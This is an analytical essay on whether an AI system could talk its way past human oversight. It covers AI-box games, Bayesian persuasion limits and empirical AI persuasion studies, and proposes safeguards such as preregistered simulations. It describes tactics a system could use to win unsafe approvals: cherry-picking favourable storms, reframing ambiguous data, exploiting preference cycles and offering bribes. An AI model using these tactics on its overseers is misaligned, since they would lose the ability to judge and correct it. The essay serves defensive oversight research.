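*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* argues that if Yudkowsky could really talk his way out of a box half the time, he should have some chance of talking his way out of a real prison within a few hours, and doubts that he could. Prisoners do sometimes escape, and a hospital worker who commented on Datawitch's post remembered two security alerts about prisoners who had got away from their escorts during treatment. But slipping away from a guard is different from persuading one to unlock the door, and there is little sign that prisoners often manage that, though people have been trying for a very long time.

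In Byzantine Laser's forum thread *The AI Box Experiment*, a poster called Arenamontanus argued that a prisoner has to convince a system, which can be much harder than convincing a person, because the prison checks its guards' decisions and punishes disloyal ones. Another poster noted that psychologists often talk to prisoners but never carry the keys. Byzantine Laser suggested doing the same with AI by giving control of the computers to people who have little or no contact with it. These arrangements all change the channel, so they answer premise 3 but don't address premise 1. They would not help much against a prisoner who could write privately to every guard, or one whose advice the whole prison relied on.

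The comparison is limited because prisoners are no cleverer than their guards, but it still applies to the games, since the AI players were no cleverer than the gatekeepers. If humans regularly persuade lone gatekeepers in chat rooms but hardly ever talk their way out of prison, the most likely reason is that the game tests a guard without the surrounding institution. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants other people might test, and said he did not have time to run them himself.

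A real overseer could also pause the conversation. In thanking the losing gatekeeper, pinkgothic wrote that the gatekeeper would do very well in real life, where he would "have time to step away, breathe, and consult with other people". SoundLogic's change of mind suggests that this time matters. When other forum users asked whether SoundLogic still stood by the release, SoundLogic answered no "after a fair bit of thought", and described a phase of wanting to let the AI out that had lasted quite a while and then passed. If the release had taken effect a week later, SoundLogic would have had time to withdraw it.

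A pause protects the gatekeeper only if the AI has to be silent during it, because otherwise the AI can use the extra time to keep talking. Datawitch gave in after four hours and asked readers to imagine working an eight-hour shift every day guarding a superhuman AI.

### The one-sentence game

Yudkowsky also proposed a much harder version of the game in a comment. *AI box*, a post, reproduces the comment and invites answers to it. The gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends that they will do so as soon as the game begins. The AI player can send one sentence before the gatekeeper has time to type anything. Yudkowsky had never played this version, but he thought he had a decent chance of winning it for a large enough stake, against an opponent who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box.

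The gatekeeper from his third game said he would bet against Yudkowsky, provided the opponent had a real motive to win. Other readers suggested opening with a line so intriguing that the gatekeeper would wait for the next one before typing. That would turn the short game back into the long one, but it would not work on a gatekeeper who types at once.

Another commenter found that the longest message the chat system allowed was about four tweets, or some 560 characters at the time. The commenter thought this might be too short for superintelligence to help enough, and argued that some such threshold must exist, since even the most convincing one-character message would hardly convince anyone of anything. The commenter is surely right that a threshold exists. A keyboard has about a hundred characters, so a person could look through every one-character message in a few minutes, and no intelligence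 could find a better one that the person had missed.

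## Whether persuasion has a ceiling

A one-character message is too short to persuade anyone. Economists have worked out another limit that applies to messages of any length, but only when the judge reasons perfectly. Premise 1 is false for such a judge, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on how far real overseers fall short of perfect reasoning.

### A perfectly rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but he must by law report the result honestly.

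If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets more convictions with a deliberately imprecise test. Out of 100 defendants, the test gives the result "guilty" for all 30 guilty people and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A "guilty" result is therefore right half the time, which just meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the test and why.

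He can't get more than 60. Before the judge hears the result, she can't expect it to move her belief in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have moved already. Her possible beliefs afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is, therefore average out to the belief she started with, which is called the prior. Let p be the prior, t the threshold, and a the probability that her belief ends up at t or above. Those cases alone contribute at least a × t to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So a × t ≤ p, which gives

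a ≤ p/t

For the prosecutor, p/t is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

Now suppose the grid engineer thinks only one in 100 of a system's proposed changes is safe, and approves a change only when she is at least 95% sure it is safe. The limit is 0.01/0.95, or about 1.05%. Out of 10,000 changes, 100 of them safe, she approves at most about 105, and about five of those are unsafe.

The limit applies to long conversations as well as single notes. If the system talks to her for six weeks and asks for a verdict when she seems most convinced, the chance that her belief ever reaches 95% is still at most 1.05%. The limit also applies if the system lies. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader who is free to hide or invent results does no better than their honest prosecutor, because a judge who reasons perfectly allows for the lying.

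But the limit protects her much less when she starts out trusting the system. If she thinks 90% of its changes are safe, she may approve up to 0.9/0.95 of them, or 94.7%. Out of 10,000 changes, that is about 9,474, including 474 of the 1,000 unsafe ones, even though she is right about 95% of the changes she approves, as she intended. This also assumes that her 90% estimate is accurate. If the system has switched to proposing only unsafe changes without her knowing, she could wrongly approve nearly half of them.

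### How the limit fails

The AI-box games suggest that real people don't reason this way. Gatekeepers who were almost certain they would hold out gave in more often than they expected, though they were not a random sample.

The limit assumes that the judge knows how the persuader chose the evidence and draws exactly the right conclusion from it. It also assumes that the persuader can't change what the judge wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out payments to the judge, and by the same reasoning their limit doesn't cover threats, or flattery that makes her want to please the system.

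An overseer who is mistaken about how the system chose its evidence can be badly misled. Suppose safe changes restore power faster in 80% of simulated storms and unsafe changes in only 40%. A favourable storm is then twice as likely if the change is safe. If the engineer believes that the system picked its storms at random, each favourable one doubles her odds that the change is safe. If she starts at odds of 1 to 99, eleven favourable storms bring her to 2,048 to 99, which makes her more than 95% sure.

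But even an unsafe change does well in about 80 storms out of 200, so the system can always find eleven to show her. An engineer who knew that it reported only favourable storms would learn nothing from them and would stay at 1%. A single mistake about how the storms were selected has raised her approval rate from at most 1.05% to 100%.

Preregistration can remedy this mistake. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Developers could likewise require the system to list its simulations before running them and to report them all. The engineer would then know how the system had selected its evidence, as the limit requires.

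A persuader who adds no evidence is harder to guard against. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who offer a new interpretation of facts the listener already knows. The paper assumes that people adopt whichever interpretation makes those facts look most likely.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that the entrepreneur's chance of success was the same throughout, and at first considers every possible chance equally plausible. The investor therefore estimates the sixth startup's chance of success at (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. A persuader who wants the investor's money says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. That raises the estimate to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

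The persuader's story also fits the record better: two failures followed by three successes have a probability of 1/12 under the persuader's story and 1/60 under the investor's. The investor therefore switches, even if the original assumption was true. The persuader succeeds by choosing where to split the record after seeing it. If the two failures had come last, the persuader would have told a different story or none. Beliefs formed this way no longer average out to the prior, so the p/t limit doesn't apply.

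Schwartzstein and Sunderam find a weaker limit in its place. A listener's belief in a conclusion can't rise above her prior belief in it divided by the probability of the facts under her own explanation. For example, one successful free throw can't convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James. Ordinary players make free throws all the time, so the fan's own explanation fits the throw better than any story that makes it a sign of rare genius.

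A persuader can move an engineer from a prior of 1% to a threshold of 95% only if the facts had a probability of at most 1.05% under her own explanation. She will often meet such facts. If she regards seven test results as coin tosses, the exact sequence she sees had a probability of 1/128, or 0.8%. A persuader could then bring her above 95% if she would accept any story that fits the results. The investor, if equally open-minded, could reach 99% instead of 80%. So more data can make the engineer easier to mislead if the data are open to interpretation, while data with only one possible reading protect her.

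Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply their theory to *Good to Great*, a management book by Jim Collins. Collins picked eleven companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what they had in common. When the book came out in 2001, the claim that the companies had made a leap fitted their share prices eight times better than the claim that they had been the same all along. Their shares did slightly worse than the market over nearly two decades after that. The book was still among the five best-selling business books in 2016–17.

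The theory probably overstates how easily people are misled. In its basic version, listeners never invent their own interpretations and don't discount a story because the person telling it stands to gain. Engineers do both, at least sometimes. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold when listeners are more sceptical. They also find that a persuader facing several people does better with private messages tailored to each one, which supports having all the reviewers of a grid change read the same note.

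### The cost of finding the right words

Neither theory covers how hard it is to find a winning message. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (Wojtowicz, 2024) describes a persuader who has a stock of true facts and must select some that raise a listener's belief above a threshold. The listener takes the selection at face value, like the engineer who thought the storms were random. Choosing is difficult because each fact can change what the others mean. For example, it is alarming to read that a grid change shortens the breaker delay, unless the note adds that a separate device enforces the delay anyway. With 60 facts there are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, more than a billion billion.

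Wojtowicz concluded that the problem is NP-complete, so anybody can quickly check whether a selection works, but there is probably no quick method that finds one in every case. Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why law, politics and advertising employ so many skilled people, and why listeners accept selections they could never have put together themselves. However, the quick check only establishes that the selection would persuade the listener, not that the conclusion is true.

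Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found a mistake in Wojtowicz's proof. The proof used a listener who demands certainty, and persuading that listener is easy. Every true fact rules out some possibilities and never brings one back. So if any selection of facts proves the claim, all the facts together prove it too, and the persuader can state everything. Grastien then proved that the problem is still hard in the general case, where the listener accepts less than certainty. In that case, a fact can rule out possibilities that favoured the claim, so the persuader may do better to leave it out.

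If an engineer insists on proof, the system gains nothing by presenting facts selectively, as long as the facts it presents are true and she can follow them.

For lower thresholds, the result shows only that some cases are hard. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy, as it is with the storms, where the system just lists the favourable ones. Finding the best assignment of airline crews to flights is hard in much the same sense, but airlines assign crews every day because a good assignment is enough. Similarly, a system may struggle if it has to persuade every engineer about every change, but probably won't if it only needs to succeed fairly often.

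### Arguments for a ceiling

Some people compare persuasion through a narrow channel to chess with a handicap. A program far stronger than any human would lose to an average player if it had only half its pieces, because it would have too few ways to use its intelligence. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that can send only 300 words might persuade no better than a clever human.

How much the handicap matters depends on its size. Chess programs have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. Nobody knows whether a 300-word limit is more like losing a knight or losing half the pieces. The answer must depend on what decision the AI wants, since getting an engineer to approve a routine-looking change takes far fewer words than getting her to join a cult.

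A narrow channel also limits what the system can learn about its overseer. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a score from 1 to 100 carries at most 6.6. After 200 scored notes, the system has received at most about 1,330 bits from her, roughly as much as two lines of text, which is too little to reconstruct a mind. But it has also read what millions of other people wrote, and she resembles them in most respects. She can keep from it only what makes her unusual, and only if it has no other source of information about her, such as her email.

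Brains may also be too chaotic to predict. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month, because tiny errors in their measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If thoughts behave like the weather, no system could work out on Monday which sentence would make the engineer click "approve" on Thursday. An exact simulation of her brain might also take more computing power than anybody has.

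A persuader usually doesn't need that kind of prediction. Forecasters know that winter will be colder than summer, and shopkeepers know that sweets sell well beside the till, whatever any one customer does. In a conversation, the system can also adjust after each reply, so it doesn't have to predict every reply in advance. It can't adjust if it can send only one note, so unpredictability protects her more from a single note than from a six-week exchange.

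Chaos is a more serious obstacle to level 5, complete control of a person's behaviour. Even if every action has a brain state that would cause it, there may be no message that leads to that state, though people who think level 5 is possible sometimes assume there must be. A text reaches the brain only through the eyes and the reader's interpretation of it. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on particular neurons, but they had to make the neurons sensitive to light and expose the brain first, and a seizure is a much cruder effect than a decision.

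The economist Bryan Caplan rejects the strong form of the objection. He is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way."

Caplan is probably right about that case, in which a very short message has to make him do something he has every reason not to do. But ten words can be enough when the listener trusts the speaker. "The reactor is leaking. Leave now by the east gate" would empty a power station if it came over the loudspeakers, because people would assume the speaker knew about a leak. An engineer who approves changes most days on the advice of a system that has usually been right is much easier to persuade than Caplan is in his example.

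Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made a related point in a 2016 talk, using Stephen Hawking's cat as an example. However closely Hawking modelled the cat's behaviour, his intelligence would not have got it into its carrier if it didn't want to go.

Cat owners can get round this by planning, for example by leaving the carrier out for a week with food in it. A bigger problem with applying the comparison to oversight is that a cat is safe from arguments because it doesn't understand any. The engineer could make herself equally safe by never reading the notes, but then, like a gatekeeper who refuses everything, she would be no use for training.

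The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a better reason to expect a ceiling. He argues that people are much less gullible than they seem, because evolution favoured those who checked whether a speaker was trustworthy and had their interests at heart. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids*, uses this idea to explain why advertising and propaganda usually have small effects, and suggests that there may be limits on how persuadable people are. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* guessed that evolution has probably also pushed human skill at persuasion quite far already, because persuading others has long helped people to have children. The commenter saw no such pressure on mathematical skill, and so expected superhuman mathematics long before superhuman persuasion.

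In experiments, AI out-persuaded expert humans in written conversation. These results count against a ceiling at the human level, but they don't show how far above it the ceiling is. Vigilance also depends on cues that an AI system can lack. It doesn't get nervous, it can keep its story consistent over a thousand pages, and it may have an excellent record. In Rushing's essay, ordinary vigilance did not protect the politician, whose sources all led back to the same AI.

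Still, vigilance probably helps overseers more than it helps most people. A shopper may not notice that an article is an advertisement, but the engineer knows that the developers trained the system to win her approval. If she asks how the note would have read had the change been unsafe, she is doing roughly what the perfect judge does, and the p/t limit becomes more relevant to her. But she will sometimes reject a safe change because the case for it looked too good.

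### Arguments against a ceiling

Some humans are far more persuasive than others, so any limit must be well above the ordinary level. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon, and argues that a superintelligence could do anything they did. Sceptics reply that such people owed their success to circumstances. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. Rasputin's power over the Russian royal family rested largely on their belief that he could heal their sick son, and people who did not share that belief murdered him.

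The post answers that an AI could wait for its chance too, and that Hitler and Lenin weren't merely lucky, since they wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. This is a fair point, but these leaders also had newspapers, posters, armed followers and a receptive public. Their careers are better evidence about an AI with access to millions of people than about one that writes notes to an engineer.

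A system could also have a combination of skills that no single person has. It might remember every conversation, know what specialists in many fields know, and think for hours about each reply. Another commenter on the post suggested that if a system could simulate somebody accurately, it could try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked, which would make persuasion an ordinary optimisation problem.

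Somebody replied that arguments are only part of persuasion. They gave the example of Daryl Davis, a Black musician who got members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it, and credited his success less to his arguments than to something like cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. They added that a big, frightening man and a small child need different words to persuade people. Some human skills may therefore be useless to a speaker that everybody knows is a machine. But they had no answer to the idea of testing arguments on a simulation. That method depends on how accurate the simulation is, which again raises the problems of chaos and of how little the system can learn about one engineer.

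### Inconsistency and honest deals

Even a system that never lies can exploit inconsistencies in people's preferences. Suppose the engineer compares changes two at a time. She prefers A to B because it restores power faster, B to C because it is cheaper, and C to A because it is easier to maintain. A system that controls the order of the comparisons can make any of the three win, even though she follows her own preferences at every step. To get A, it has her compare B with C first, so that B wins and then loses to A. To get B, it starts with C against A, and to get C, it starts with A against B.

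This lets the system choose only among options that she ranks in a circle. If a fourth change is worse in every way, no order of comparisons will make it win. She can also discover the circle by comparing all three pairs, and the developers can prevent the trick by setting the order themselves.

Some people think that honest persuasion alone would make a superintelligence dangerous. The easiest way to get people to do something is often to find an action that benefits both them and you, and show them that it does. Lyndon Johnson built much of his influence in the US Senate of the 1950s this way. For example, he persuaded senators to swap committee seats so that more of them got the seats they wanted, and they knew they owed this to him. A system with information about what thousands of people wanted could find far more deals than Johnson did.

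Such a system might become very influential, but it would not necessarily win many false verdicts. If it gives the engineer only honest evidence about a change, and she understands how it chose that evidence, it will get safe changes approved much more often than unsafe ones. The danger comes when it offers her something else, such as a promise to clear her backlog of fault reports if she approves the change today. The offer could be genuine and she might gain by accepting it, but it isn't evidence about whether the change is safe. The p/t limit doesn't cover this kind of offer, which is effectively a bribe.

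### Inputs that steer people

Experiments on much simpler decisions have shown that machines can find inputs that steer people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used neural network models of human choice to create an adversary that pushes people's choices toward a chosen target. It succeeded in all three tasks they tested. In one, people repeatedly chose between two boxes in the hope of a reward, and the adversary controlled the rewards. In another, people had to press a button for one symbol but not for another, and the adversary arranged the symbols to cause mistakes. The third was a game of trust between an investor and a trustee.

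Jon Whittle, who then ran the data science arm of CSIRO, the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, said people chose the adversary's preferred box about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. He said the arranged symbols increased mistakes by almost 25%.

The adversary did not persuade anyone with words, and real overseers would not let a system control their rewards. But it learned to steer people by practising on an artificial imitation of them, much as a system does when it practises on a reward model.

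Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether adversarial examples also affect people. They computed small changes to photographs that made artificial networks misclassify them, then showed the altered photographs to people. In one experiment, 38 people saw each picture very briefly and chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Their error rate was higher than with control pictures, in which the same changes were upside down, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

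Some of that effect may have come from the changes covering up important parts of the picture. The researchers therefore ran three more experiments with smaller changes, no time limit and almost 400 people in each. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph and picked, for example, the one that looked more like a cat. They chose the version that the networks favoured more often than the 50% expected by chance. The confidence interval for this bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

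Earlier studies had used stranger pictures and drawn criticism. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued that people agreed with the networks only weakly, and that the agreement depended on which pictures and answers the researchers chose. A network had confidently labelled a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. People might well pick "volcano" from a list of unrelated words, so the critics had them choose among a lighter, a missile, a table lamp and a volcano, which all look somewhat like the picture. Veerabadran's team avoided part of the problem by having people compare two versions of one photograph.

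An effect of a few percentage points could not make the engineer approve a change that she thinks is unsafe. The effect appeared only when the two pictures were nearly identical or flashed too briefly to see properly, and people looking normally still see the original object. So these experiments offer very little support for level 5. They also show that researchers can find such inputs without access to anybody's brain, because changes they computed on artificial networks slightly affected people too.

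A small bias could matter more in training. Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of nearly equal outputs and choose one kind six percentage points more often than an even split. That kind wins about 5,600 comparisons instead of 5,000. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, and the reward model would learn to score that kind higher. Nobody has yet shown that text can bias people in the same hidden way.

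### What this means for premises 1 to 3

The three premises are, in short, that a winning message exists, that the system can find it and that the channel lets it through.

| Argument | Premise | Effect on the premise |
|---|---|---|
| The p/t limit | 1 | False for a judge who reasons perfectly and starts out doubtful |
| Misread selection, new interpretations | 1 | More plausible for real judges |
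| Computational hardness | 2 | Doubtful for every case, plausible for many |
| Few words, little feedback | 2 and 3 | Weaker the narrower the channel |
| Chaos and the cost of simulation | 2 | Weaker for exact control and for single notes |
| Vigilance | 1 | Weaker, unless the system has earned trust |
| Caplan's ten words, Hawking's cat | 1 | False for some verdicts |
| Exceptional persuaders, combined skills | 1 and 2 | More plausible, mainly with a wide channel |
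| Inconsistent preferences | 1 and 3 | True for some verdicts if the system sets the order |
| Honest deals | 1 and 3 | More plausible if the system has something to offer |
| Steered choices and altered images | 2 | True for simple choices, barely for perception |

Taken literally, premise 1 is almost certainly false. There are things no message would make Caplan do, and a perfectly rational engineer with a prior of 1% would reject nearly every unsafe change. But the weak form of the objection requires only that overseers sometimes misread how the system selected its evidence or accept a neat story about ambiguous results, as most people do, including experts.

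Premise 2 is harder to judge. The successful searches involved boxes, symbols and photographs, which are very different from an argument about circuit breakers. But nothing in the theory shows that a capable system would fail to find a persuasive argument of that kind, and computational hardness doesn't protect an engineer whose system can list the favourable storms.

The ceiling on persuasion therefore depends on the judge, the verdict and the channel. Developers have the most control over the channel. They can lower the ceiling without changing the engineer or the system by requiring all the simulation results, limiting the system to one note and setting the order of comparisons.

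## How far people have been moved in experiments

Theory can't settle how far real people can be persuaded, but researchers have measured how far today's AI systems move them. In most of the experiments, a participant rates a statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), chats by text with a persuader for several minutes, and then rates the statement again. Other participants chat about something unrelated, and the difference between the groups, in points, is the persuader's effect. A persuader with unbounded power could move every participant to either end of the scale.

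### AI against expert humans

The most demanding comparison so far is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policies for a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AIs were leading commercial models instructed to argue by giving information.

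The researchers kept looking for humans who could beat the AI. They began with 132 ordinary online workers, then recruited 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Next they recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically already held about 10,000 persuasive conversations each.

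The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average, further than any of these groups did:

| Human persuaders | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was. The highest score was 9.9 points, from a coached debater, which was below the AI's average.

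The AI also converted more of the people who began by opposing the policy. After 14 minutes of chat with an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. They presumably had no strong reason to give way on these questions. The rest of those who talked to an AI stayed opposed or moved to neutral, even though the AI had beaten world champions.

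In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Donations matter here because giving a verdict is also an action, and people's opinions may be a poor guide to their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour. A 13-point shift in opinion therefore doesn't tell us how much more often the grid engineer would click "approve".

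Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about elections, but it helps the engineer only if her decision can wait or be reversed. In training, she gives her verdict straight after reading the note, when the effect is strongest.

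### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test this, the researchers added a constrained AI that wrote messages of about 55 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. The constrained AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

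The constrained AI's conversations had as many turns as before, so it wrote roughly 350 words in total instead of 1,900. The number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

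This is the best experimental evidence that developers can weaken a persuader by limiting how much it can say. A single 300-word note is about as long as the constrained AI's whole conversation. The engineer also has a reasonable chance of checking 12 claims before lunch, but not 37 that arrive faster than she can read them.

However, the constrained AI still moved people by nearly ten points, about as much as a very good human, who can also mislead people. The researchers changed the length and the speed together, so their separate effects are unknown. Their models outperformed humans by making more claims, and a more capable system might choose its 12 claims much better. The limit also applies to honest systems, which may need more than 12 facts to make a sound case for a change that is several thousand lines long.

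### Methods, size and personal details

Measurements from today's models would soon be useless if persuasiveness grew quickly with model size, but early results suggested that it did not. Bocconi University describes a March 2025 study in which 24 models, the largest being GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, wrote messages of about 200 words on American political issues. Nearly 26,000 people took part. The messages moved opinion by 5.77 points on average, about as much as a message written by a human, and the researchers predicted that models ten times larger would move opinion by less than one additional point. Larger models did better mainly because their messages were more reliably coherent and on topic.

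Those models are long out of date, and the plateau may have been a limit on single messages more than on persuasion in general. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single message for one model and 52% more persuasive for another. This is another reason to prefer a note that the engineer can't reply to, although even the single messages moved people by about seven points.

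In these experiments, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, gaining ten points from computing power alone would take about two million times as much. This suggests that making a model bigger isn't enough to make it irresistible, though it would be rash to extrapolate that far.

The way developers trained and instructed a model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, differing only in later training, were 3.5 points apart. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Subtler techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that more recent models beat standard campaign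 advertisements by differing amounts.

Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg's team gave some models the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and political party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. A system that can't find out much about the engineer may therefore lose less persuasive power than one might expect. But a short questionnaire reveals far less than six weeks of daily conversation would, so the result is weak evidence about a system that knows her well.

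The team also tried a small version of the search that premise 2 requires. They used 56,283 conversations to train a predictor of how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for models with freely available weights and about 0.6 for commercial ones. Searching with a predictor of human responses therefore does work, but choosing among 12 to 20 replies found none that dramatically changed listeners' minds. A search through millions of replies might find much more persuasive ones, or it might just find replies that the predictor wrongly rates as persuasive.

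Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive models and methods and estimated a maximum effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The maximum applies to models from early 2025 in chats of at most ten turns. The researchers mention theories of communication that predict hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, but their results don't show where such a limit would be.

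### True and false answers

Most of these experiments concern policies, on which a person can change her mind without making a mistake, whereas an overseer's verdict can be wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to oversight by using a quiz. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and were rewarded for accuracy. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human with a financial incentive to succeed, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Participants knew that the advice might not be helpful.

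Quiz takers followed the model 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. They followed human persuaders 85.1% and 35.4% of the time, respectively. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, while those with a model trying to mislead them got 55.1% right.

The participants still accepted right answers almost twice as often as wrong ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the persuader is honest. Suppose the engineer approved safe and unsafe changes at the same rates as the participants accepted right and wrong answers. If half of the system's changes were safe, about 66% of the changes she approved would be safe. If only one in ten were safe, about 18% of the changes she approved would be safe, even though she would reject most of the unsafe ones.

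Participants did learn from being misled. Each new question reduced their acceptance of the model's wrong answers by about 1.6 percentage points, while their acceptance of its right answers showed no clear decline. After confidently recognizing a deception, people followed the model's later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found the same pattern. This kind of learning protects people from a system that lies often, but it would do much less against one that gives 200 honest answers before it lies.

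When people had less firm knowledge to rely on, AI argued for false claims about as effectively as it argued against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly.

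Large changes of belief were more often towards the truth. The AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. So even when it was allowed to lie, and people had started in the middle of the scale, it rarely came close to converting them. After an AI corrected the false claims in a second conversation, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

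The same team then told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction, and lowered belief about as well as before. Nearly all the theories were false, so the model still led people towards falsehoods with mostly true claims, as a note about 40 favourable storms might do. A misaligned system could also ignore an instruction to be truthful. Checking the model's claims before the engineer reads them would give developers more protection.

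In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested whether manipulative tactics make a model more persuasive, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They told one version of the model to use tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency, and gave another the same goal without those tactics. In conversations about public policy, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions were about equally effective.

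On other subjects, manipulation sometimes helped. When participants chose between food supplements, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the other version. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. Engineers reading about circuit breakers may therefore not respond like voters discussing a policy, however easy or hard to persuade those voters seem.

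### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People have little time to come to trust a chatbot in a fifteen-minute conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a trusted adviser. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

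Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote among participants on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The covert chatbot rarely got a chance to argue. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations,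 and the participants with the most openings moved no further than those with the fewest.

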